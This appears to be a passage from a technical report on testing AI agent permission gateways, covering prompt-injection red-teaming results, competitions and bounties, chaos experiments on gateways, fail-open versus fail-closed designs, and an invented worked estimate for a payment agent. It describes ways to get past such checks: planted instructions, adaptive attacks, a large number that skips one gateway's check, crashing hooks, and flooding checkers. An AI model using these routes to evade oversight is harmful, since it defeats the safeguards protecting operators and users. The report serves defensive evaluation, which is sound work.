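Adapting an attack to its target can greatly increase its success rate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The two organizations then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in the simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*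 reports that the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they were not designed for.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in tests of 12 published defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences add instructions to the agent's prompt. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks got past these two, compared with more than 95% of attacks from a program that kept revising its attempts.

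Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results do not show what an attack would cost or how many real attackers would succeed. They also predate auto mode, so they are a warning about fixed tests in general and not evidence about that gate.

Fixed tests also go out of date. By mid-2026 Anthropic had retired a benchmark built from a 2025 red-teaming competition, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The replacement comes from newer competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5. In September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The September test also passed some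 requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not make attacks more likely to succeed, so the new attacks probably explain most of the increase.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs evaluated auto mode against prompt injection at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, or about 42 of 720.

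The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models with 720 runs each, that is two successes in 2,160 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to hijack, so the evaluation provides better evidence of how much Auto-review adds.

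A browser test in Anthropic's July report on Opus 5 exercised auto mode more heavily. It used 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each.

| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Three Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
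| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

Auto mode, including the probe that screens incoming text, stopped nearly all the attacks that would have hijacked Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic calls this test adaptive because the attackers refined their attacks against a model, but it does not say that they also refined them against auto mode.

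The Trajectory Labs evaluation was also a fixed test, because nobody revised its attacks after seeing what auto mode blocked. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. The agents reached the web through a browser connection that Trajectory Labs supplied, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying models rather than of every safeguard a product might have.

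Within weeks, an outside researcher reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in 60–80% of attempts in very small samples, according to Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). This is compatible with zero successes in 720 runs, because the upper bound from those runs, whether 0.4% or 4%, applies only to attacks from the same source as the 72 that Trajectory Labs used. It doesn't apply to an adapting attacker, who keeps changing the attack until it works. A few runs can be enough to show that an attack is dangerous, since three successes in five would put its success rate above about 19% with 95% confidence.

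Even a long series of failed attacks by real people does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail. Willison (2026) makes this point about an open challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, though he accepts that training models to resist such attacks seems to work.

### Finding, repairing and retesting

Red-teaming improves a gateway only if someone fixes the weaknesses the attackers find and then checks the fixes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this cycle for the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the instruction several times before settling on a final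 version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed and adjusts the safeguards around it.

The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI released a retrained agent in response but did not publish attack success rates from before and after retraining, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the agent became.

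Anthropic reports that, in tests of its browser agent, an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards reduced the rate only slightly, to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

The retest needs attacks the developer has not seen, like the set Apollo Research kept to itself in its pilot on auto mode. Once the developer has studied the successful attacks from such a set and repaired the gateway against them, the next round needs new ones.

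The choice of attacker affects what this cycle finds. An internal team can read the gateway's rules and the classifier's reasoning, so it can find weaknesses faster than an outsider, but it may share the builders' assumptions. An outside firm is less likely to share them but usually has only a few weeks. Automated attackers can run continuously, and OpenAI expects its own to improve as its models do. A competition draws on far more people, and a bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report.

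### Competitions and bounties

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour the competition targeted. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

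*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

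Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The score on a fixed test therefore depends heavily on which model the testers used to develop the attacks. If a company's gateway stops every attack collected on a weak agent, the company has learned little about whether the gateway would stop attacks developed on a strong one.

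Anthropic has also held one-week bug bounties with Gray Swan. In the round it reported in June 2026, experts competed for prizes by attacking several companies' models in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.19% against Claude Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 14.29% against the most vulnerable model.

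The Claude models in this bounty ran without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers would use them. This makes the Claude results more impressive, but it also means the bounty did not test auto mode. The two competitions likewise measured how easily attackers could mislead an agent, not how many of its harmful actions a gateway would stop. To test a gateway, red-teamers have to attack the agent and the gateway together.

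### What to measure over time

A single red-teaming exercise produces a list of weaknesses, but a programme that continues for months can also show whether the gateway is getting harder to defeat.

**Effort to the first success** is the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker spends before an attack succeeds. For its report on Opus 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, that number would have been about 27, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Any average should count the scenarios where the attacker never succeeded as "more than 200 attempts", since leaving them out would make the system look weaker than it is.

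The effort an attack takes also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A company whose agents do both kinds of work needs a breach rate for each.

A fair comparison between versions requires an attacker that is similarly prepared for each. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 against Sonnet 5. But it had trained against Sonnet 4.6 and not Sonnet 5, so Anthropic warns against comparing the two results directly. An operator can get a fairer comparison by training the attacker for the same length of time against each version.

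**New findings per week** shows whether attackers are running out of ideas. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but many were repeats. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in their later analysis. An operator should count attacks that share a template as one finding. The operator should also divide the weekly total by the hours that the red team worked, because a fall from eight findings to two could just mean that most of the team was away.

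**Time to repair** is the time from the discovery of a weakness to the release of a fix. If a red team finds two weaknesses a week and each takes two weeks to repair, the gateway has about four known weaknesses at any time. If the team finds more each week and repairs don't get faster, that number grows.

**Recurrence** is the share of repaired weaknesses that return, for example after the developer changes the classifier's model. Measuring it requires replaying old attacks several times after every change, because an attack can fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on each model. If an unrepaired weakness lets an attack through half the time, one failed replay is weak evidence of a repair, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Small variations on the attack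 are worth replaying too, in case the repair blocks only the original wording.

### Why the success rate does not carry over to real attacks

None of these measurements gives the share of real attacks that would succeed, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an attack. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports an average success rate of 12.7%, but it calculates that rate by user session, and one session can contain many attempts.

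The rate also depends on whether attackers reuse an attack that works. In Anthropic's bounty, each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. If someone failed 499 times and then succeeded with an attack that works half the time, the recorded success rate would be 0.2%. A criminal with the same attack could email it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and about 500 of the attacks would succeed.

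Other features of red-teaming make the rate too high. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied could read the agent's conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of security in real deployments. Anthropic adds that real attackers who try repeatedly are more likely to be noticed.

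These errors run in opposite directions, so an operator cannot correct for them by scaling the rate up or down. Red-teamers also create their own attacks, so an operator cannot use their results to estimate the base rate. The weaknesses they find are still real, and an operator can justify fixing them without knowing how common attacks are.

### Threat-led tests of live financial systems

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms, including banks and insurers, to test critical systems at least once a year. Firms that the authorities classify as critical are also expected to undergo threat-led penetration testing every three years, according to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor. In these tests, an authorised red team uses intelligence about real attackers to imitate their methods against the firm's live systems.

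Threat-led penetration tests under the EU's DORA regulation cover far more than ordinary security tests. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, an unofficial guide to the law, says they run on live systems for at least 12 weeks. According to Penetrify (2026), a security vendor, they include technology supplied by other companies. Bureau Veritas' *What is Threat Led Penetration Testing and why does DORA require it?* says they also examine the firm's staff and procedures.

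A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the firm's defenders do not, so the test shows whether they would notice an attack and how they would respond. TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect* explains that the authority has its own team for the test, with at least two test managers. The authority also validates the scope, and the law sets standards for the testers' skill and reputation. These safeguards matter because a careless test could interrupt payments or expose customers' data.

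Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings. According to Blaze Infosec's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA*, the February 2025 update to TIBER-EU, the European framework on which DORA's testing standards are based, made this joint review compulsory.

An operator could test an agent gateway in much the same way. A few people with the power to stop the test would know about it, but the staff who handle escalated actions would not. The test would then cover the whole path from a planted instruction to the human response, including whether anyone realised that several blocked actions belonged to one attack. The red team would need test accounts and agreed limits on what it could change, because some of its attacks would probably succeed.

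Three years between tests would be too long for a gateway that changes as often as auto mode. DORA also calls for testing after major changes, upgrades and incidents, which suits gateways better. The operator would test again whenever the classifier's model or rules change or the agents gain access to a new tool.

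## Chaos engineering on the gateway itself

Red-teamers usually attack a gateway that is running normally. But a gateway depends on networks, databases and AI models, and when one of these slows down or stops, the gateway may let through an action it would otherwise block. Chaos engineering tests for this by deliberately breaking parts of a running system, within limits.

### Netflix's method

The method comes from Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers behind the company's video service. It runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Netflix later added a monthly exercise that simulates the loss of a region of Amazon's data centres.

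*Principles of Chaos Engineering* sets out a method in which engineers first choose a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally. Netflix uses the number of videos users start each second. The engineers predict that a fault will not change this output, introduce the fault for one group of users, and compare that group with a control group. For example, they could make the service that records where viewers stopped watching fail for a small share of users, then check whether those users start fewer videos than the control group.

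The principles also call for realistic faults, live traffic, automatic repetition and limits on the damage. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of academic and industry writing, adds that teams set thresholds at which an experiment stops automatically.

Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. For a gateway, a missing verdict is an error of this kind. The code that handles it seldom runs, so a mistake there can stay hidden for a long time.

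### A safety rule instead of uptime

Netflix wants its service to stay available, so if the component that remembers a viewer's place fails, the video starts from the beginning, which is only a slight inconvenience. A gateway designed the same way would let actions run when its check fails. Its uptime figures would look excellent even while the agents' actions went unchecked.

In a chaos experiment on a gateway, the prediction should be that a safety rule holds, such as "no payment leaves without a verdict". The operator can test it by comparing the payment service's log with the gateway's. Uptime is still worth measuring, because people tend to switch off a safeguard that keeps stopping their work.

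This rule requires only that a verdict exist, so a gateway that instantly allowed everything would never break it. Sending forbidden canary actions during the fault shows whether the gateway still blocks the most obvious dangers. Planted incidents and red-teaming test whether its verdicts on harder cases are right.

Security teams already use chaos engineering to test other safeguards. *From Lemons to Peaches* (2023) recommends experiments that cover staff as well as software and argues that such experiments can reveal a misconfigured control before an attacker finds it.

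### Failing open and failing closed

When a gateway cannot get a verdict, it must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). The gateway in *Faramesh* (2026) denies an action whenever its checker crashes or times out.

But stopping an action can be dangerous too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, warns that failing closed may cause failures in time-critical operations. A software agent could face the same problem if it took a website down for maintenance and the gateway then refused the command to bring it back online.

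Some designs therefore treat actions differently according to risk. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a late verdict blocks a high-risk action, but a lower-risk action may proceed if the system logs and escalates it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a robot gateway that fails closed except for a few pre-authorized emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help. An attacker who can disable the checker can still take any action on such a list, so the list has to be short.

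A checker can be easy to disable. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a gateway Shaw built. One of its four entry points, meant for coding agents, could not process whole numbers of about nine quadrillion or more, so the check never ran on a request that contained one. The gateway refused such a call if it was set to fail closed, but by default it failed open. It then did not stop the call or record a decision, which left only the coding agent's own permission checks. An attacker who controlled the agent could have avoided the gateway's check by adding one large number to a request.

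A developer can also accidentally build a gateway that fails open. Claude Code can run a company's checking program, called a hook, before each tool call. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the hook blocks a call by ending with error code 2. After any other error code, Claude Code shows the error and carries on. A program that crashes often ends with code 1, so a crash would let the call proceed. Newer versions have a setting that makes a failed hook block the call.

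Auto mode mostly fails closed, but a long outage can still weaken it. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a personal blog post by finisky, reports that an unstable classifier often sends users back to manual approval. In Anthropic's study, manual approval stopped few of the planted commands. A company's fixed "deny" rules still provide some protection, because Anthropic's software applies them before it consults the classifier.

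### Six faults to introduce

| Fault | If the gateway fails open | If it fails closed | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker times out | Actions run unchecked | Actions stop | Agents cannot work during an outage |
| The policy store is stale | Withdrawn permissions still work | Actions stop until the gateway confirms its rules are current | A brief network fault halts everything |
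| The model behind the checker changes | Untested verdicts take effect | The old model stays, or people decide | Upgrades take longer and reviewers have more work |
| A tool's description changes | Rules may no longer apply to the tool | The tool is unavailable until someone reviews it | A harmless rewording disables a useful tool |
| The log pipeline drops events | Actions run without a record | Actions wait for a record | Every action is slower, and a full disk stops them all |
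| The reviewers' queue overflows | Waiting requests go through | Waiting requests expire | Legitimate work is lost |

A checker can time out simply because it is busy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a load test in which about 1% of checks took longer than 100 milliseconds once traffic reached 30 requests per second. At that rate, a gateway that stopped waiting after 100 milliseconds would let through about 26,000 calls a day unchecked, even if no component had failed. Tests should therefore include a slow checker as well as one that has failed.

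A tester can simulate a stale policy store by cutting the gateway off from the store, withdrawing a permission, and then trying to use it. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) refuses requests when it cannot confirm that a permission is still valid. If it allowed them, an attacker could cut the gateway's connection to the store and keep using a withdrawn permission.

A changed model is harder to notice because the gateway keeps returning verdicts on time. The tester can make a copy of the gateway, replace its model with one that allows everything, and measure how long the operator takes to find out. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures from system records, includes a similar fault that makes a safety check record "pass" for a request that breaks the policy. The benchmark rates this fault as hard to detect.

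Changes to a tool's description can disable a rule, just as the mismatch between "recipient" and "recipients" did in the case Yu and colleagues found. In Shaw's gateway, a rule that permits only certain destinations does not apply if the request arrives without a destination, so the call goes through. Shaw also removed the arguments from requests on their way to the checker. In 97 of 217 cases the verdict stayed the same, and only comparing the original request with the one the checker received revealed the fault. Testers should make this comparison too, because a missing argument that does not change the verdict now may change it under a later policy.

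Logging often fails open because developers don't want it to slow their product. Shaw describes a commercial gateway for language-model traffic whose first logging queue silently lost data in live use. But waiting to save each record can be slow. Shaw also describes a prototype by Beshane whose logging component handled about 27,000 requests per second when it saved records in batches, but about 240 when it saved each one before answering.

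The reviewers' queue can overflow without any technical fault. If ten people can each review 40 requests a day and 600 arrive, 200 go unanswered. If the gateway approves requests that nobody has answered in time, those 200 take effect unreviewed. An attacker could create this backlog deliberately by making agents send many suspicious but harmless requests. The tester can create a smaller backlog the same way, or temporarily lower the queue's limit.

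### Faults in tools and faults in gateways

Most published fault experiments with agents break the agent's tools. They test how well the agent copes, not whether oversight continues.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents with faults based on problem reports from 1,774 open-source tool projects. The faults included error messages, wrong answers and tools that never replied. Across 1,350 runs, some with faults and some without, they reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion.

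Other experiments make a tool give false information. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one fault makes an airline tool report that it has changed a flight when it has not. In 44 of 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. The order of events matters in gateway tests too, because a log that contains both a payment and a verdict does not show that the verdict came first.

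Studies that break the gateway itself are much rarer. The most detailed, *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), tests whether Oathpost still records every decision when something it depends on fails. Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection and a full disk, and ran each five times. The test used 155,946 requests, including those in runs without a fault. The gateway never returned a decision without recording it.

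To show that the test could detect a loss, Shaw also changed a database setting so that the gateway could answer before its record was safely on disk. Over five runs, crashing the database erased seven decisions. The gateway's records are linked so that changing an old one breaks the links after it. But losing the newest records only shortens the chain, so the built-in check still passed every time. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with a separate list of the answers that clients had received.

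Slowing the database disrupted the gateway almost as much as killing it. About 8% of the requests sent during the fault received a decision when Shaw killed the database, and about 12% did when Shaw delayed each message to and from it by 50 milliseconds. Each decision needs several exchanges with the database, and other decisions have to wait until that decision is finished. The gateway's health check responded every time except when the gateway itself was killed, so an operator watching only that check would not have noticed the other faults.

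Shaw ran a smaller test to see what happened to agents' calls when the database, the gateway or a cache crashed. Half of the calling threads used a role configured to fail closed, and the other half used one configured to fail open.

| During and around the three crashes | Role that fails closed | Role that fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6,163 | 5,647 |
| Refused | 364 | 0 |
| Ran without a decision in time | 0 | 168 |

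The second role was in a trial mode that never blocks anything, so the 168 calls would have run anyway. They would have been unprotected in a gateway meant to block dangerous actions.

In the main test, about 3.6% of all decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time an agent using Oathpost's standard software would have stopped waiting. If that agent fails closed, the log shows an approved action that never ran, so an auditor cannot treat the log as a list of what the agents did.

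Shaw warns against treating the 125,112 recorded decisions as independent tests, because losses are likely only in the moments around a fault. If each fault counts as one test, most kinds of fault were tested five times. Five clean results show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a loss per fault is below 45%. To show that it is below 5%, Shaw would need 59 clean repetitions of each kind of fault. The main test also contained no calls that the gateway was supposed to block, and all the results come from one developer's own system on one laptop.

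### Choosing which faults to test

A gateway can break in far more ways than anyone can test. In *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), Google's Yury Niño proposes choosing faults by the harm they could cause. The framework, Fragere, combines chaos engineering with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis. The analyst lists unacceptable losses, maps which parts of the system control which others, and looks for commands that could lead to a loss, such as one that arrives too late. Each serious case becomes an experiment in a test environment.

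One of Niño's examples is a bank's customer-service agent. If the bank's systems respond slowly, the software between them and the agent might time out while the agent is still trying to complete the transaction. The proposed experiment delays calls to the bank by five seconds under heavy traffic. It counts as a failure if the customer sees a time-out and the bank has not processed the transaction. An experiment should also look for cases where the customer sees a time-out but the bank does make the payment, because the customer may then try again and pay twice. Niño gives no measured results.

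Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends that companies running agents inject faults at least monthly, outside live systems, and write down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It also recommends quarterly exercises in which staff respond to deliberate failures. The guidance is about keeping agents working, so a company that applies it to a gateway has to add its own safety rule, or a gateway that fails open could count as a successful fallback.

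### A worked experiment

All figures in this example are invented. The online shop from the canary example tests what happens when its checker is slow. Its agents issue 30,000 refunds of $10 or less each week. A program delays the checker's answer by ten seconds for a random 1% of these refunds and monitors another 1% as a control group. The gateway should stop waiting after five seconds and refuse the refund, and the agent should try again later.

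The shop predicts that no refund will go out without a verdict. For every refund in both groups, it compares the payment service's log with the gateway's and checks the order of events. It also counts duplicate refunds and customers who need help from a person. Before starting, it sends a test refund that skips the gateway's check, to confirm that the comparison detects it.

The program stops the experiment and removes the delay as soon as one refund lacks a verdict or is duplicated. It also stops if the share of other refunds that succeed drops more than two percentage points below the previous week's level. An engineer can stop the experiment by hand at any time.

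| Result | First run, delayed | Second run, delayed | Second run, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 7 | 300 | 300 |
| Refused after five seconds | 6 | 300 | 0 |
| Paid without a verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers who needed help | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The first run ends after about four hours, when an $8 refund goes out without a verdict. The engineers find an old setting on the email server that lets a refund proceed if the gateway takes more than five seconds. Neither the hourly canaries nor a rehearsal on a test copy had revealed this, because the checker had always answered the canaries in time and only the live server had the setting.

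After the engineers correct the setting, the second run finishes without a violation. With 300 delayed requests, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such delays lead to an unchecked refund. If only 60 of the requests came through the email server, the upper bound for that route is about 5%. Because the gateway failed closed during the delays, nine more customers needed help than in the control group.

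The result applies to delays that affect one refund at a time. If the checker became slow for everyone, thousands of agents might retry at once and overload it further. The shop would need to test that separately, preferably on a copy of the system.

### Experimenting on a live safeguard

Deliberately weakening a safeguard in a live system is hard to justify if a real attack could arrive during the test. A failed experiment at Netflix might interrupt a video, but an unchecked agent could permanently delete data. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* states a strong preference for experimenting on live traffic, while AWS and Niño recommend test environments.

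Operators can do most of this testing away from live systems. They can replay recorded traffic through a copy of the gateway, break the copy's database or checker, and see which actions it would have allowed. They must verify that the copy has no working connection to real tools, given the security exercises in 2026 that turned out to be connected to the internet. Shaw's study shows how much such a test can find on a single laptop. But a copy can differ from the live system in a detail that matters, as the old email setting illustrates.

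A small live experiment can cover that difference at low risk. If one in 100,000 refund requests is fraudulent, an experiment that delays 300 requests would include a fraudulent one about once in 330 runs, and that request could cost the shop at most $10. Attackers could raise that risk if they knew when the experiment was running, so the shop should keep the schedule private. The shop also has to protect the program that introduces the delay, because anyone who controls it can interfere with the checker.

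The same reasoning does not justify live experiments on actions that could cause severe or permanent harm. For those, the operator can send only harmless canary actions through the weakened path and leave the check on real actions untouched. A failed experiment then harms nobody, but the operator finds fewer of the faults that depend on real traffic.

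## Combining the results for one gateway

A company that tests one gateway by several methods gets several different numbers. Auto mode has six published figures that a reader could take for its miss rate, and they range from 0% to 81%.

| Figure | Dangerous actions tested | Tester | Traffic | Version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 planted-instruction scenarios, ten runs each | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Invented tasks | July 2026 | Up to 0.4%, or 4% if repeat runs always agree |
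| 5.7% | 1,000 generated data thefts | Anthropic | Synthetic | March 2026 | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| 7% | Synthetic attacks, number unpublished | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Real coding sessions with attacks inserted | Mid-2026, after repairs | Unknown |
| 11% | 1,053 commands swapped into permission prompts | Anthropic, through a research vendor | Coding task in a test environment | Mid-2026 | 9% to 13% |
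| 17% | 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Employees' sessions | March 2026 | 9% to 30% |
| 81% | 142 actions beyond what the user had authorized | Ji and colleagues | Simulated system administration | April 2026 | 74% to 87% |

The six figures average 20%. Five of them have a published sample size, and pooling their cases gives 10%, or 6.7% with Trajectory Labs' runs on all three Claude models instead of one. These averages differ only because some testers ran more cases than others, and none reflects any company's traffic.

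The figures also measure different parts of the system. The 0% is the share of attacks that got past the agent, the probe and the classifier together, and the agents resisted almost all of the attacks unaided. The 5.7%, 7%, 11% and 17% show how often the classifier allowed a dangerous action that it checked. The 81% also includes actions that never reached the classifier, so it reflects both coverage and detection.

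Some of the figures predate changes to Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has since added "hard deny" rules, under which the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The 5.7% figure for data theft is from before this change, and Anthropic's August account gives no new result for the same 1,000 attempts.

A company choosing among the figures should look for the test most like its agents' work, including in how much is at stake. In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 88.1% of dangerous actions in low-risk environments, with a false block rate of 9.2%. In high-risk environments, it missed 74.7%, with a false block rate of 34.8%.

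### Which method answers which question

Most of these figures concern detection. To learn about coverage, availability and response as well, a company has to combine methods.

| Method | Coverage | Availability | Detection | Response | Cost | Risk to live operations | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Little | No | Yes | Automatic blocks only | Low | None if isolation holds | Tools and attacks unlike the real ones |
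| Live observation | Routes already in use | Past outages | False blocks, few misses | Overrides | Low, higher with audits | None | Misses that nobody notices |
| Canary actions | Listed routes | Longer outages | Blatant cases only | Whether blocks hold and alerts arrive | Low | Low | Routes that nobody listed |
| Planted incidents | If they enter where real calls do | No | Yes | Reviewers' decisions | Medium | Low | Dangers that nobody imagined |
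| Red-teaming | Finds gaps | Finds gaps | Finds weaknesses | Yes, if staff have no warning | High | Medium | How often real attackers would succeed |
| Chaos experiments | Little | Yes | No | Overloaded reviewers | Medium | High on live systems, low on a copy | Faults that nobody chose |

Red-teaming can expose a weakness in any of the four areas, and the other methods can supply the numbers needed to estimate how many dangerous actions the gateway stops.

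### A worked estimate for a payment agent

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices and carries out customers' payment requests. Payments leave by three routes: customer chat, invoices and an overnight file of small payments.

Canaries show that payments in the overnight file reach the payment system without a verdict from the gateway. The file carries 2% of payments, so coverage is 0.98 if dangerous payments use the three routes in the same proportions as harmless ones.

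Chaos experiments on a copy of the system show that the gateway lets a payment through when the checker takes more than three seconds. In the live logs, the checker takes that long for 0.5% of payments, so availability is 0.995.

The bank's fraud team plants 300 dangerous payments in recorded sessions, and the gateway flags 270 of them. Its detection rate is therefore 0.90, which the vendor would probably advertise.

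The gateway blocks 80% of flagged payments outright and sends the other 20% to staff. In drills, staff uphold 30 of 50 correct flags, or 60%, and approve the rest. Response is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

The share of dangerous payments that the gateway stops is the product of the four:

0.98 × 0.995 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.81

| Step | Share | Dangerous payments lost at this step, out of 1,000 |
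|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.98 | 20 |
| Availability | 0.995 | 5 |
| Detection | 0.90 | 98 |
| Response | 0.92 | 70 |
| Stopped | 0.81 | 807 remain |

About 193 payments in 1,000 get through, nearly twice the 100 expected from the detection rate alone. With 300 planted incidents and 50 drills, the 95% interval for the overall share stopped is roughly 77% to 85%, treating coverage and availability as exact.

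The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption about which flagged payments go to staff. A gateway usually escalates the cases that are hardest for it to classify, which may include the dangerous ones. If staff decided half of the dangerous flagged payments instead of a fifth, response would fall to 0.80 and the product to 0.70. The bank can check the assumption by counting how many of its planted payments the gateway escalates.

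The four shares may also be related. If the checker is slowest at the end of the month, when fraudsters send most of their fake invoices, availability for dangerous payments is below 0.995.

### When an attacker knows the weak route

The product is an average over all three routes, but an attacker who can choose will use the route on which the gateway stops the least. The gateway stops 82% of dangerous payments on the chat and invoice routes and none in the overnight file. An attacker who learns this can send the agent an invoice with hidden instructions to put the payment in the file, and if the agent complies, the gateway will never check it. The gateway would stop 73% of dangerous payments overall if one in ten came from such an attacker, and 40% if half did.

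Which repair to make first therefore depends on who causes the danger. Sending the overnight file through the gateway would add less than two percentage points to the share of an agent's honest mistakes that is stopped, while perfect detection would add nine and perfect reviewers seven. But if the danger is an informed attacker, sending that file through the gateway would raise the share stopped from zero to 82%.

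Once the bank has closed that route, the attacker may look for another case where the check does not apply. Availability has the highest of the four shares, but an attacker who can flood the checker with requests can make it time out whenever a fraudulent payment is due. The bank should first repair any weakness an attacker can choose to use, even if it affects few payments today, and then use the product to rank the rest.

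### Spending a limited testing budget

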